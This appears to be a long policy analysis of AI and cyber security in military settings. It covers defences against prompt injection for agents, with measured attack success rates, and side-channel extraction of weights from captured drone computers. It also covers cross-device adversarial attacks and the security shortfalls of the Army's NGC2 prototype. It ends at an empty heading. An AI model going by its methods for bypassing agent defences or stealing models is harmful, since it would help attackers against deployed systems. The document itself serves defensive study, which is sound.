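Filters add a second check. Anthropic's probes inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it, and another filter blocks dangerous actions. In a test with 110 web-browsing scenarios, the two together cut the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to zero. Against the adaptive coding attacker, the probes alone cut the success rate from 57% to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

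Filters can also interfere with each other. Anthropic has a separate filter that stops Fable 5.1 from helping with risky hacking and passes such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the adaptive coding test, every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A cyber defence agent routinely handles hacking material, so a filter like this could keep passing its work to the more vulnerable model.

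Neither training nor filtering guarantees protection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) cites earlier research in which adaptive attackers raised their success rate against twelve popular defences from almost zero to over 90%. Willison (2026), a software developer who has long written about prompt injection, said that 6,000 failed attempts on one system did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. He advised against using such systems where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

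Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. This provides a narrow guarantee. If the software enforcing the permissions has no flaws, an agent without access to the price list cannot send it, however the email is worded. The extra work is mostly administrative, since somebody has to decide what each of the 100,000 or so agents on GenAI.mil may open. If the limits are too tight, the agent keeps stopping to ask for access, and users will press for broader permissions.

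Separating trusted from untrusted text by design offers a broader guarantee. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a system of this kind called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "read each email, summarise it, send a receipt". A second model reads the emails but has no tools, and can only fill in the blanks in that program. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of information came from and checks every action against fixed rules. If *u* is the user's request and *d* and *d′* are any two emails, the aim is that

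planned actions(*u*, *d*) = planned actions(*u*, *d′*)

The program has no step that adds an attachment, so the sentence about the price list cannot add one. CaMeL completed 77% of a set of simulated office tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

That is a minor drawback for routine paperwork, but the design is poorly suited to work such as cyber defence, where an agent has to choose its next step from what it finds in the logs and nobody can write the whole program in advance. The guarantee is also limited to actions and does not cover whether the output is true. If the second model reads several emails together, a sentence in one of them could still make it leave a rival's offer out of the summary.

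Human approval can stop an attack that every other defence has missed, but its design matters. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask the user before acting. On deliberately tricky workplace tasks, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. But the policy is text that the model reads, so an attacker who misleads the model may also stop it from asking. It is safer for separate software to hold every outgoing message until a person releases it, and to show that person the real recipient and attachments instead of the agent's description of them.

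Even then, people get used to clicking "approve". If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, its user will see a malicious request about once every 100 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. The depot could require approval only for messages that send an attachment to an outside address. An officer who sees three such requests a day has time to open each attachment and notice if it is the price list.

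## What can an enemy learn from a captured device?

An enemy who recovers a drone can take it apart, copy its storage and run its model thousands of times without the owner's network defenders seeing. In July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced strike drone, hit an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Its operators had launched it towards a petrol station, but software on board chose the exact target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the computer modules from this drone and from intact test drones were unencrypted. Ukrainian investigators could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object it had learned to attack. The weights were presumably just as easy to copy. *A Russian drone chose its own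 target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the module was recovered from the wreckage, so an army can't rely on the warhead to destroy it.

Ukraine routinely studies captured weapons. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) describes 35 newly identified components, including a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, in a cruise missile. Russia uses these civilian modules in several types of strike weapon, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). A method for reading data from one module may therefore help with the others.

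An enemy can learn even from a list of the device's parts. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that intercepted V2U drones lacked the radio parts an operator would need to control them, so Ukraine could conclude that jamming an operator's link would not stop the drones.

### Four attackers and three questions

The fullest public account of the problem is *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It argues that calling a device "secure" means little without saying against whom, and describes four attacker profiles, shown here with military examples added.

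| Profile | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Choose what the sensor sees and watch how the device responds | Parking decoys under a drone to see which ones it follows |
| Software control | Control an application, driver or operating system outside the protected area | Malware from a maintenance laptop |
| Device capture | Read storage, use debugging connections, measure power use or radio emissions, and cause some faults | A field team with a crashed drone |
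| Laboratory access | Also open up the chips and probe their circuits | A state laboratory |

The profiles are only roughly in order of difficulty. Malware can cause some hardware faults without anyone touching the device, and someone holding a drone does not automatically control its protected software. Oesch and colleagues also want every security claim to state the attacker's resources: the number of queries or measurements, the time, the equipment and the number of captured devices. A drone that resists one engineer for a weekend may not resist a laboratory that has a year and 20 captured drones.

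They then ask three questions about any design: what an attacker can get from one device, what that makes possible against the others, and how defenders can detect unauthorised changes and recover from them. The paper is a review with proposals and reports no experiments of its own, so the evidence for each protection has to come from other work.

### How physical access exposes the weights

The easiest way to get the model is to copy its file from storage, as the Ukrainian investigators probably could have done. Encrypting the file prevents this, but the device has to decrypt the weights to use them. An attacker who controls the operating system, or finds a debugging connection that the manufacturer left open, may be able to copy the decrypted weights from working memory. Another approach is to disturb the power supply briefly so that the processor skips a security check.

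If none of this works, an attacker can still measure the chip's faint radio emissions, which vary with the numbers it is processing. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used these emissions to recover weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards. A network builds up each weighted sum in steps, and each step depends on one or a few unknown weights, the previous total and an input the attacker knows. For every possible value of a weight, the team predicted how the emissions would vary over many inputs, then kept the value whose predictions best matched the measurements. A 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer can test them all.

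On the older Jetson Nano, the team recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network. This took up to 20 million measurements, collected over ten days. On the newer Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters from the first layer. On that device, later layers process four 8-bit weights at once, which raises the number of possible values from 256 to about 4.3 billion.

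Horvath and colleagues lacked the resources to extract a whole model but thought a state could do it. At their rate of six minutes per 16-bit weight, extracting five million weights would take one machine about 57 years, but 1,000 machines could finish in about three weeks.

The attack is also getting easier. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, recovered all 288 first-layer weights of a small network on the Orin Nano, using about 100,000 measurements on average, compared with up to 3 million in the earlier work on that board. Both attacks assume the attacker knows the network's layout, but this is a modest obstacle. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, could tell 15 common layouts apart on a Jetson Nano from the board's emissions.

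Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and advised users to prevent physical access. An army can't follow that advice for a drone it expects to crash behind enemy lines.

An attacker can also imitate the model without extracting its weights. They can show the captured drone as many pictures as they like, record how it labels them, and train their own model on those labels. The copy won't be exact, but it may be good enough for designing evasion patterns.

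### From one drone to the whole fleet

A pattern designed to fool the captured model should also fool other drones that run the same weights. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cross-node attack. In the paper's tests, adversarial training stopped none of these attacks, because all the devices ran the same hardened model.

The enemy may also learn how the drones communicate, what software they run and which passwords they store. If all the drones share one password, an attacker may not need a pattern. Oesch and colleagues therefore want every device to have its own credentials and limited authority, and no device in the field to store the key that signs updates for the fleet.

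### What each protection covers

Authenticated start-up verifies the digital signature on each piece of software before the device runs it. A related check on updates stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. These checks protect against altered software but don't stop anyone from reading the weights.

A trusted execution environment is a walled-off part of a processor that the rest of the system, including the operating system, cannot read or change. Oesch and colleagues think it is most useful for controlling access to the model's decryption key, which it releases only after the device has proved that it is running approved software. Sen and Dasgupta note that many of the smallest chips lack full support for trusted execution environments.

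Where a device has protected memory, it is usually too small for a whole model. A system called DarkneTZ puts only selected layers there, which leaves the others exposed. This is a particular problem if the owner adapted the model from a public one, as an army might do with a YOLO detector, because the enemy can download the original and use it to help work out what the hidden layers do. Another system, Slalom, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary chip and checks the results, but this exposes the weights to that chip.

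In the CLKSCREW (2017) and Plundervolt (2020) attacks, researchers broke into the trusted execution environments, or protected areas, of Arm and Intel processors by misusing the chips' own power-management controls. Those results apply to particular products, but they show that a trusted execution environment does not automatically protect a captured device.

Some designers build the model into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they can configure after manufacture. Depending on the type of FPGA, they can encrypt the circuit design, disable the connections for reading it back and store keys in protected memory. Weights that the chip loads from separate memory need their own encryption. In 2020 the Starbleed attack broke the encryption on two older families of Xilinx chips, using only the connection through which the chip receives its design. Buyers therefore have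 to assess each chip family separately.

Masking defends against attacks like BarraCUDA. The chip splits each sensitive number into random parts. A 7 might be 3 + 4 in one calculation and −12 + 19 in the next, so measuring one part reveals little about the whole. The protection has to cover every step, including transfers to and from memory. One research group reported an overhead of 4.7 to 5.4 times in a combined measure of chip area and delay. A masked design that runs as fast as the original might therefore need about five times the circuit area, which is a lot for a small drone.

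Shuffling the order of the calculations adds less overhead, but researchers have recovered the shuffled order from the same kind of measurements. Oesch and colleagues insist on testing each countermeasure against an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

### When the enemy sets off the alarm

Some chips have voltage and temperature sensors and erase their keys when they detect tampering. Without the keys, the encrypted model is useless to whoever has the drone. But an enemy who can trigger the erasure on purpose can use it to disable the device. Oesch and colleagues give the example of an attacker shutting down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment.

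An enemy could use one captured drone to learn which voltage dip or temperature triggers erasure, then look for a way to cause it in the rest of the fleet during an attack. Ordinary conditions could also trigger erasure by mistake. If a cold battery did so on one flight in 500, a fleet making 5,000 flights would lose about ten drones.

Making the sensors less sensitive reduces false alarms but makes it easier for a careful attacker to avoid detection. One alternative is to load the key just before take-off into memory that loses its contents without power. The drone can then unlock its model without contacting headquarters, even if its communications are jammed, and a crash that cuts the power also erases the key. But if the drone comes down intact with its battery connected, the key and the decrypted weights may still be in memory when the enemy arrives.

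### Changing the weights without changing the answers

Another way to hinder measurement is to keep changing the numbers the chip processes. Oesch and colleagues discuss one such method, which also appears in a 2024 patent application from the chipmaker NXP. It works because many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers.

Take a layer of two neurons. Each one multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. This last step is called ReLU. The next layer combines the two results into an output, *z*:

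*h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*),  *z* = *Vh* + *c*

The device now picks a matrix *P*, which changes the order of the neurons, and a matrix *D*, which multiplies each neuron by a positive number. It replaces the weights and biases with

*W′* = *DPW*,  *b′* = *DPb*,  *V′* = *VPᵀD*⁻¹

Here *Pᵀ* reverses the reordering and *D*⁻¹ reverses the scaling. Suppose that *P* swaps the two neurons, and that *D* then multiplies the new first neuron by 2 and the new second one by 5. With *c* = 4 and the input *x* = (2, 1), the numbers are as follows:

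| | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron's weights | (1, 2) | (6, −2) |
| Second neuron's weights | (3, −1) | (5, 10) |
| Biases | (1, −2) | (−4, 5) |
| Next layer's weights | (2, −1) | (−0.5, 0.4) |
| Results of the two neurons, *h* | (5, 3) | (6, 25) |
| Output, *z* | 2×5 − 1×3 + 4 = 11 | −0.5×6 + 0.4×25 + 4 = 11 |

Every weight is different, but the output is still 11. The same is true for any input. Multiplying a number by a positive factor before ReLU has the same effect as doing so afterwards, so the changed layer produces *h′* = *DPh*. The next layer then calculates

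*V′h′* + *c* = *VPᵀD*⁻¹*DPh* + *c* = *Vh* + *c*

This can hinder an attack like BarraCUDA, which needs many measurements of the same weight. If a position holds 1 in some measurements and 5 in others, combining the measurements no longer reveals a single value.

The method doesn't help against other attacks because the changed model still gives the same answer as the original for every picture. A painted pattern that fools the original also fools the changed version. An imitation trained on the drone's answers works just as well as before. An enemy who copies all the changed weights from memory at one moment has a complete working model.

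The protection is partial even against measurement. Because the scaling factors are positive, signs stay the same. For the input (0, 2), the original second neuron reaches −4 before ReLU and its changed counterpart reaches −8, so an attacker could still see that the neuron is inactive. Changing the weights only at start-up may also not be often enough. BarraCUDA's measurements on the Orin Nano took one day. If all 3 million were taken in that day, the average was 125,000 an hour, so one hour would provide more than Kraken needs on average. An attacker with the drone on a bench can leave it switched on to keep the weights unchanged. Changing the weights for every picture would prevent this but use more computing power and memory.

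The method also has practical problems. An 8-bit weight can't exceed 127, so a weight of 30 can't be multiplied by 5, and rounding can slightly change the model's answers. The scaling fails with some alternatives to ReLU, including the one in YOLOv10, although reordering the neurons still works. Each change also alters the model's digital fingerprint, so a simple integrity check can't distinguish a legitimate change from an enemy's replacement. Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method adds anything to masking and shuffling.

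### Locked models and watermarks

A hardware-bound model works properly only with a secret key stored in its device, so it gives poor answers if an enemy copies its weights to another computer. But researchers studying one such scheme, HPNN, recovered information about the key from the locked weights and the model's answers, without reading the key itself. Hardware binding also does not stop an enemy from showing pictures to the captured drone, where the model still works.

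Watermarks help a model's owner after a theft. A developer can hide a mark in the weights, or train the model to give an unusual answer to a few secret inputs. A company can use the mark to prove ownership in court, but that is of little use against an enemy army. A separate mark for each drone could be more useful. If an army found its own model in a captured enemy drone, the mark might show which lost drone the copy came from and which fleet needed a new model. The mark would have to survive retraining and comparison with other copies. A watermark does not stop the enemy from using the model privately, and an enemy who only wants to design camouflage never has to put the copy where its owner could find it.

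### A different model in every drone

The enemy will probably learn something from a captured drone, but the owner can try to make that knowledge less useful against the rest of the fleet. Oesch and colleagues propose giving devices different models, made by changing the starting weights, the training images or the network's design. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so different weights don't guarantee different weaknesses. Earlier researchers trained groups of models to have different weaknesses, but intended the models to run together and combine their answers. Nobody has established whether such training protects a fleet in which each drone runs only one of the models.

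Two October 2026 papers from a single research group test an approach that takes fewer resources: making variants by altering one trained model. The first system, VeilNN, changes both the weights and the network's layout. Attacks designed on one variant succeeded against the others 45.5% of the time. The success rate rose to 80.0% if the attacker had the original model. At the strengths the team recommends, the variants lost an average of 3.29% accuracy.

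*Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes BMO, a system that treats each neuron's set of weights as an arrow, keeps its length and adds random noise to its direction. BMO stopped 68.7% of cross-device attacks on average and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. When the attacker had the original model, BMO stopped at most 46% of attacks.

BMO's figures look better partly because its test was easier to pass. It counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen, whereas VeilNN's test counted any wrong answer. For an army hiding a tank, any wrong label would do. Both tests used stored pictures from standard collections, such as handwritten digits and everyday photographs, and mostly involved faint changes to the pixels. Neither included printed patches, military vehicles or a real fleet.

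VeilNN's result allows a rough estimate of how many variants an army would need. Suppose a pattern always fools the variant it was designed on and fools 45.5% of the others. If every drone runs the same model, the pattern fools the whole fleet. With ten variants in equal numbers, it fools 10% + 0.9 × 45.5%, or about 51% of the drones. With 1,000 variants, it still fools about 46%. Against an enemy with one captured drone, ten variants would therefore give most of the benefit of 1,000 and need far less testing.

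Varying the networks between drones protects them less as the enemy captures more. With ten variants, an enemy capturing drones at random would need about 29 on average to get a copy of every variant, and could then look for a pattern that fools them all. Giving each drone a unique variant avoids this, but if the variants all come from one original, the enemy can average them to get closer to it. When the differences are independent random noise, averaging 25 copies cuts the noise to about a fifth. VeilNN changes the layout of each network partly to make such comparisons harder.

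Oesch and colleagues therefore want researchers to build attacks from one captured device, then from several, and report how well they work against devices the attacker has not seen. Until someone does this, per-device diversity is plausible but lacks fleet-level evidence. The extra work it creates is more certain. The owner has to make, test and update every variant, and when a drone misses a truck, its unit has to find out whether the fault is in all the models or only that one.

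### After the loss

Defenders also need to detect when someone has altered a device that is still in use, such as a sensor left overnight in a field. They can compare its software with an approved list, or send it test pictures with known answers. The test pictures might also catch a backdoor that arrived in an official update, which would be on the approved list. But a few pictures are unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger, and an altered device might recognise the test and answer correctly.

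Grounding a drone that fails a check is not always safe. Oesch and colleagues point out that isolating a healthy drone can do as much harm as an attack. A drone's owner has to decide in advance how many false alarms are acceptable and what the drone may keep doing when nobody can check it.

If an enemy captures a drone, the owner can cancel its credentials and stop sending it updates and new keys. This protects the network, but the enemy still has the model's weights. The only way to make the stolen copy less useful is to replace the model in the remaining drones with one that has different weaknesses. Light retraining on the same pictures may leave many of the old weaknesses in place.

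An army losing thousands of drones a month, as Ukraine was in 2023, could not do this after every loss. For cheap drones, it is more realistic to assume that the enemy already has the model, replace it on a regular schedule and keep secrets such as shared passwords off the device. Masking and tamper sensors make more sense on a few expensive aircraft, where losses are rare and the model may stay in service for years.

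## What is a consistent security footprint, and does uniformity help?

"Consistent security footprint" has no settled official definition. Officials usually say "posture", which they apply to both single weapons and whole organisations. The Department of War, for example, wants officials to have a near real-time view of "cybersecurity risk posture". Breaking Defense (2025) reported plans for scorecards on the "cyber posture" of weapons in the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run military operations. Neither term specifies what two systems must have in common to count as consistent.

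### Identical controls, equal protection or comparable evidence

Consistency could mean every system uses the same security products with the same settings. That is simple to order and inspect, but a drone's small computer cannot run a data centre's monitoring software. The same controls also protect some systems less well than others, depending on where they are. Disk encryption protects a server behind a guarded door much better than it protects a drone that an enemy can take to a laboratory.

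It could instead mean that every system reaches the same minimum level. If *pᵢ* is the chance that an attacker takes over system *i* within a year, and *m* is the highest chance the owners will tolerate, the condition is

*pᵢ* ≤ *m* for every connected system *i*

The Army applies a rule of this kind to its financial systems. According to a U.S. Army memo (2025), system owners must implement a minimum set of controls to get or keep an authorisation to operate. The Army takes failing systems offline until their owners fix them.

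A consistent footprint could also mean that everyone proves their security in the same way. Scorecards would help, as would reciprocity, in which one organisation accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. But comparable evidence doesn't make anything secure, since two commands could fill in the same scorecard and both score badly.

A consistent security footprint aims to stop an enemy from using a poorly protected system to reach a well-protected one or feed it false data. This requires every connected system to meet the same minimum level of protection and to provide comparable evidence, so that others can tell whether it does. Systems can meet these requirements without identical controls, which are often a poor way to do so.

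Nobody can measure *pᵢ* exactly, so a workable minimum has to describe a result that testers can check. For example, it might require that stealing one device never gives an attacker a key that works on another. A data centre could meet this requirement mainly by keeping thieves away from its servers, and a drone could meet it by carrying only its own key.

### Consistent between what?

Security can be consistent across the armed services without being consistent across devices and software services (programs offered over a network), and vice versa. Suppose the Army and the Navy both patch their data centres within a week and their tablets within a year. The two match, but an attacker can enter either through a tablet. If instead the Army patches everything within a week and the Navy patches everything within a year, each is consistent internally, but a command system that takes feeds from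 both is exposed to the Navy's delays.

The gap between services is hard to close partly because so many organisations are involved. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) lists almost 440 organisations that conduct cyberspace operations, with about 61,000 military and civilian staff. Most of these organisations either align with US Cyber Command or remain under a service. The obstacles to closing the gap between devices are mostly technical, such as limited computing power and lost connections.

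Systems that share data should meet common security requirements first. A tablet that sends target positions to Maven needs to meet Maven's minimum security requirements long before two unconnected payroll systems need to match each other.

### The weakest link

Suppose ten systems each have a 1% chance of compromise in a year, and the chances are independent. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one of them is

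1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If one owner neglects a system and its chance rises to 30%, the figure becomes

1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.70 ≈ 36%

Making the other nine systems perfect would only bring this down to 30%. Repairing the neglected one would bring it back to 9.6%.

How much this matters to the other owners depends on how the systems are connected. If they are separate, a well-run system keeps its 1% chance of compromise whatever its neighbour does. If an intruder in any system can move to all the others, every system has a 36% chance of compromise, and the average number of compromised systems rises from 0.39 to 3.6. If barriers between systems stop an intruder nine times out of ten, a well-run system has about a 4.7% chance of compromise, ignoring longer routes through several systems.

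Pentagon testers have long worried about such connections. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, wrote that the security of WIN-T, the Army's battlefield network, depended on the cyber defences of every command system connected to it (C4ISRNet, 2016). Fortune (2016) reported a warning from his office that the risk extended to the entire defence network.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) provides more recent evidence. The testing office's red teams used access they had gained in some combatant commands to target activity in other parts of the world, as a real enemy might. The report doesn't give a success rate. DOT&E also judged whether 12 systems could survive attack, and found that six could, two partly could and four could not, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. The sample is small, but it suggests that a mixture of strong and weak systems is normal.

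### A flaw in common

The same arithmetic can also count against uniformity. Suppose all ten systems run the same security product, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it that gives access to all ten. The table compares this with ten different products that each have an independent 1% chance of failing, ignoring other ways in.

| | Ten different products | One shared product |
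|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one system | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance of losing five or more | about 1 in 40 million | 1% |
| Average number of systems lost | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average loss is the same, but variety makes breaches more frequent and much smaller. This helps a force that can fight with nine of its ten systems, but hurts if a single breach is enough to reveal the plan of attack.

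Variety also helps only if the systems are separate. If an intruder in one can move to all the others, ten different products give a 9.6% chance of losing everything, compared with 1% for the shared product, because the attacker needs a flaw in only one of the ten.

Variety also costs money, because staff have to understand and patch each product. If spreading the same staff over ten products raised each one's chance of a breach from 1% to 3%, the chance of at least one breach would be 26%. The products may also be less independent than they look, since different companies often build on the same free software libraries.

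Shared failures have happened on a large scale. In 2020 investigators found that attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers had installed it. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* notes that the attackers kept their access for months, and warns that weaknesses in commercial products increasingly affect the Pentagon because it relies on those products. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers without any attack. CrowdStrike's product was a security tool, the kind of software that a rule requiring identical controls would put on every machine.

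Neither case shows how a more varied set of products would have fared over the same years. Those products might have had many small breaches that never made the news.

### What to share and what to vary

The two calculations point to common rules and a common minimum, with variety where it can contain a failure.

| Element | Common or varied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum protection | Common to all connected systems | An attacker looks for the lowest level. |
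| Rules for logins and permissions | Common | Moving to another system should not give a user extra access. |
| Logs and test results | Common format | Staff can follow an intruder from one system to the next. |
| Passwords and keys | Different on every device | One theft should open only one device. |
| Security products | Varied if the systems can work separately and their owners can maintain them | One flaw should not stop every system. |
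| Recognition models | Varied between groups of drones if the owner can afford the testing | A pattern designed on a captured drone should fool fewer of the others. |
| Protection above the minimum | Each owner decides | Missions differ. |

A common rule often leads to a common component, which needs more protection than the systems that depend on it. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that a single automated process would replace its decades-old paper form for requesting system access (DoW CIO, *Automated Workflow for System Access*, 2026). The process should make access rules easier to apply evenly, but an attacker who controlled it might be able to grant themselves access to many systems.

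A component whose failure would bring down ten systems must have a 0.1% yearly chance of failure to cause the same average loss as one separate system with a 1% chance. The common minimum is therefore too low for shared components.

### The Army's battlefield network

The Army's own command system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), shows how these choices work out in practice. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes its four layers:

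- applications, the tools that soldiers and commanders use
- data, a common source for those applications, with AI services to analyse it
- infrastructure, the servers and cloud computing
- transport, the radios and satellite links

In 2025 the drone and software maker Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril says it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later. The 4th Infantry Division tested this prototype, and Lockheed Martin developed another for the 25th Infantry Division.

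On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo that described it as "very high risk". The fullest public account is a Reuters report carried in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. Chiulli had three main complaints:

- **Access.** Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance or need to know.
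- **Logging.** The system kept no record of what users did, so misuse of classified information could go unnoticed.
- **Third-party applications.** The system hosted applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws still to be examined.

These faults made each other worse. One stolen password would have given an intruder access to everything, a flaw in any application might have provided another way in, and without logs the intruder would have been very hard to trace. Chiulli warned that an enemy could gain lasting, undetected access. This is the case in the earlier arithmetic where a breach of one system exposes all ten.

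Chiulli also blamed how the Army was running the project. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes a complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

The Army already had a common rule. In February 2025 it had told the owners of all its systems to check the security of their software as part of getting authorisation (Executive Gov, 2025). The protections in force still fell far short of that written standard. A prototype may not have reached the authorisation stage, which would explain the gap but would not have protected the data.

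#### The replies and the fixes

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about access, because a system built from secure components can still let every user see everything.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, presented the memo as evidence that the process was working. He said it had helped the Army and the vendor sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, an automated news summary from Particle.news, reports him saying that most fixes had taken days or weeks and that one application still needed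 work.

Army officials said the fixes had allowed an exercise called Ivy Sting to go ahead on 15 September "without delay", dev.ua reported. That was ten days after the memo. Holding the exercise shows that the Army considered the remaining risk acceptable for an exercise, which is a lower standard than readiness for war.

#### The system in 2026

By July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers tried out NGC2 in the Mojave Desert, it had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes changes that address at least two of Chiulli's complaints. Every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joins the system, and the Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its requirements. A year earlier, officials could not see what users were doing, but monitoring tools have since detected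 one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised.

The Army also changed how soldiers log in. An earlier version of the tablet software made them repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Soldiers now log in once, and further security checks run in the background. Identical controls are the wrong goal because a password rule that suits an office may be unworkable in a tank. The new login can still meet the same minimum standard if the background checks detect when someone else is using the tablet.

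Most of the public evidence for these improvements comes from the people responsible for the system. DOT&E's annual report has no chapter on NGC2, and GAO examined the system's cost and schedule rather than its security. GAO notes that after an exercise in January and February 2026, Army testers listed a review of the system's vulnerabilities as work for future events. In May the 4th Infantry Division practised fighting through cyber and electronic attacks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), but the Army did not publish detailed results.

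At the end of July, the Army declared NGC2 ready to spread to more units. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). Soldiers told DefenseScoop that equipment had overheated and that connections had failed fairly often (*'Ready, but not done'*, 2026).

The rollout will leave the Army with a mixture of old and new equipment for years. Lawrence (2026), *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reports that this corps is at first getting only the infrastructure and transport layers, which replace WIN-T. I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is getting all four layers. Its commander hopes to finish by the end of fiscal 2027, but told reporters that the pace depends on funding (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The Army tentatively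 aims to equip all 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. Even a single service therefore cannot have identical controls everywhere this decade, but it can set minimum controls for every unit that exchanges data.

#### One data layer for every division

In June 2026 the Army chose a common data layer for both test divisions. Anduril leads the work, with software from Palantir and Raft. Each division can still adapt its applications and hardware to its mission. In October the Army hired nine more companies to build applications on this layer, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026).

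This is close to the division in the table above, with common foundations and varied tools. It also means a flaw in the data layer could affect all 15 divisions and corps at once. If one formation's separate system had a 1% yearly chance of compromise, the data layer's chance would have to be about 0.07% for it to cause no more average loss than that system.

The Army has good reasons to accept the shared risk. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, complained in 2025 that its data was "siloed in all these different places". Silos slow down commanders as well as intruders. Once the Army removes the silos, permissions inside the data layer have to restrict access as the separate systems did, and the 2025 prototype lacked those permissions.

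The NGC2 case is weaker evidence about consistency between services. It concerns one service's prototype, and nobody has reported that an enemy exploited the flaws. It can't show whether the Navy or the Air Force would have done better, or whether different standards between services have caused harm. The reported findings also concern ordinary access and software security, not attacks on AI models.

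### How much freedom should each service have?

There is a serious case for letting each service set its own tolerance for risk. A submarine's missile controls need more caution than an infantry company's cheap drones. The service that runs a system knows its mission, pays to protect it and loses people if it arrives late. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll has argued that moving too slowly is a bigger risk to national defence than moving too fast. Separate decisions also add variety, which matters because a mistake in a central standard would weaken every service at once.

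A memo by Garciga (2025) shows this freedom in use. It exempted state and territorial Army National Guard networks for secret information from the normal authorisation process because the networks were due to be replaced. The Army accepted the existing risks on condition that the Guard followed interim standards and that a broader authorisation was in place. It makes sense not to spend months documenting networks that will soon disappear, but these networks belong to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information. The other services use SIPRNet too, so they might share the risk that the Army accepted.

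Suppose ten owners share a fully connected network, one of them runs the neglected system with a 30% chance of compromise, and a break-in costs each owner $20 million. Reducing that chance to 1% would cut the risk of a break-in from 36% to 9.6%. On average, this would save the system's owner $5.3 million and the whole group $53 million. If the owner had to pay $15 million for the work, it would have a financial reason to refuse, even though the group would save more than three times that amount.

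Services already accept this reasoning internally. The Army does not let each finance office decide how much risk to take. It has also merged its security assessor roles into one, and all assessors take guidance from a single command (Garciga, 2025, *Army Control Assessor Alignment Guidance*). An Air Force unit that depends on Army data has as much reason to care about those assessments as another Army unit does.

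A service should therefore be free to set its own risk tolerance where only its own mission would suffer. Where its system feeds other systems, the owners of those systems should see the evidence, agree to any exemption and know when it expires. They also need the right to refuse the connection.

However, if the Air Force cut off an Army feed that fell below the minimum, its pilots might lose track of friendly troops on the ground. In an emergency, a commander could reasonably keep the feed, mark it as less trusted and require a second source before anyone fires based on it.

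## How can one standard hold from the data centre to a disconnected device?

Software in a data centre can consult a central server whenever someone logs in or a file changes. A drone that has been offline for days has to carry enough information to make the important checks itself, and some of that information will be out of date.

### One update, from the repository to the drone

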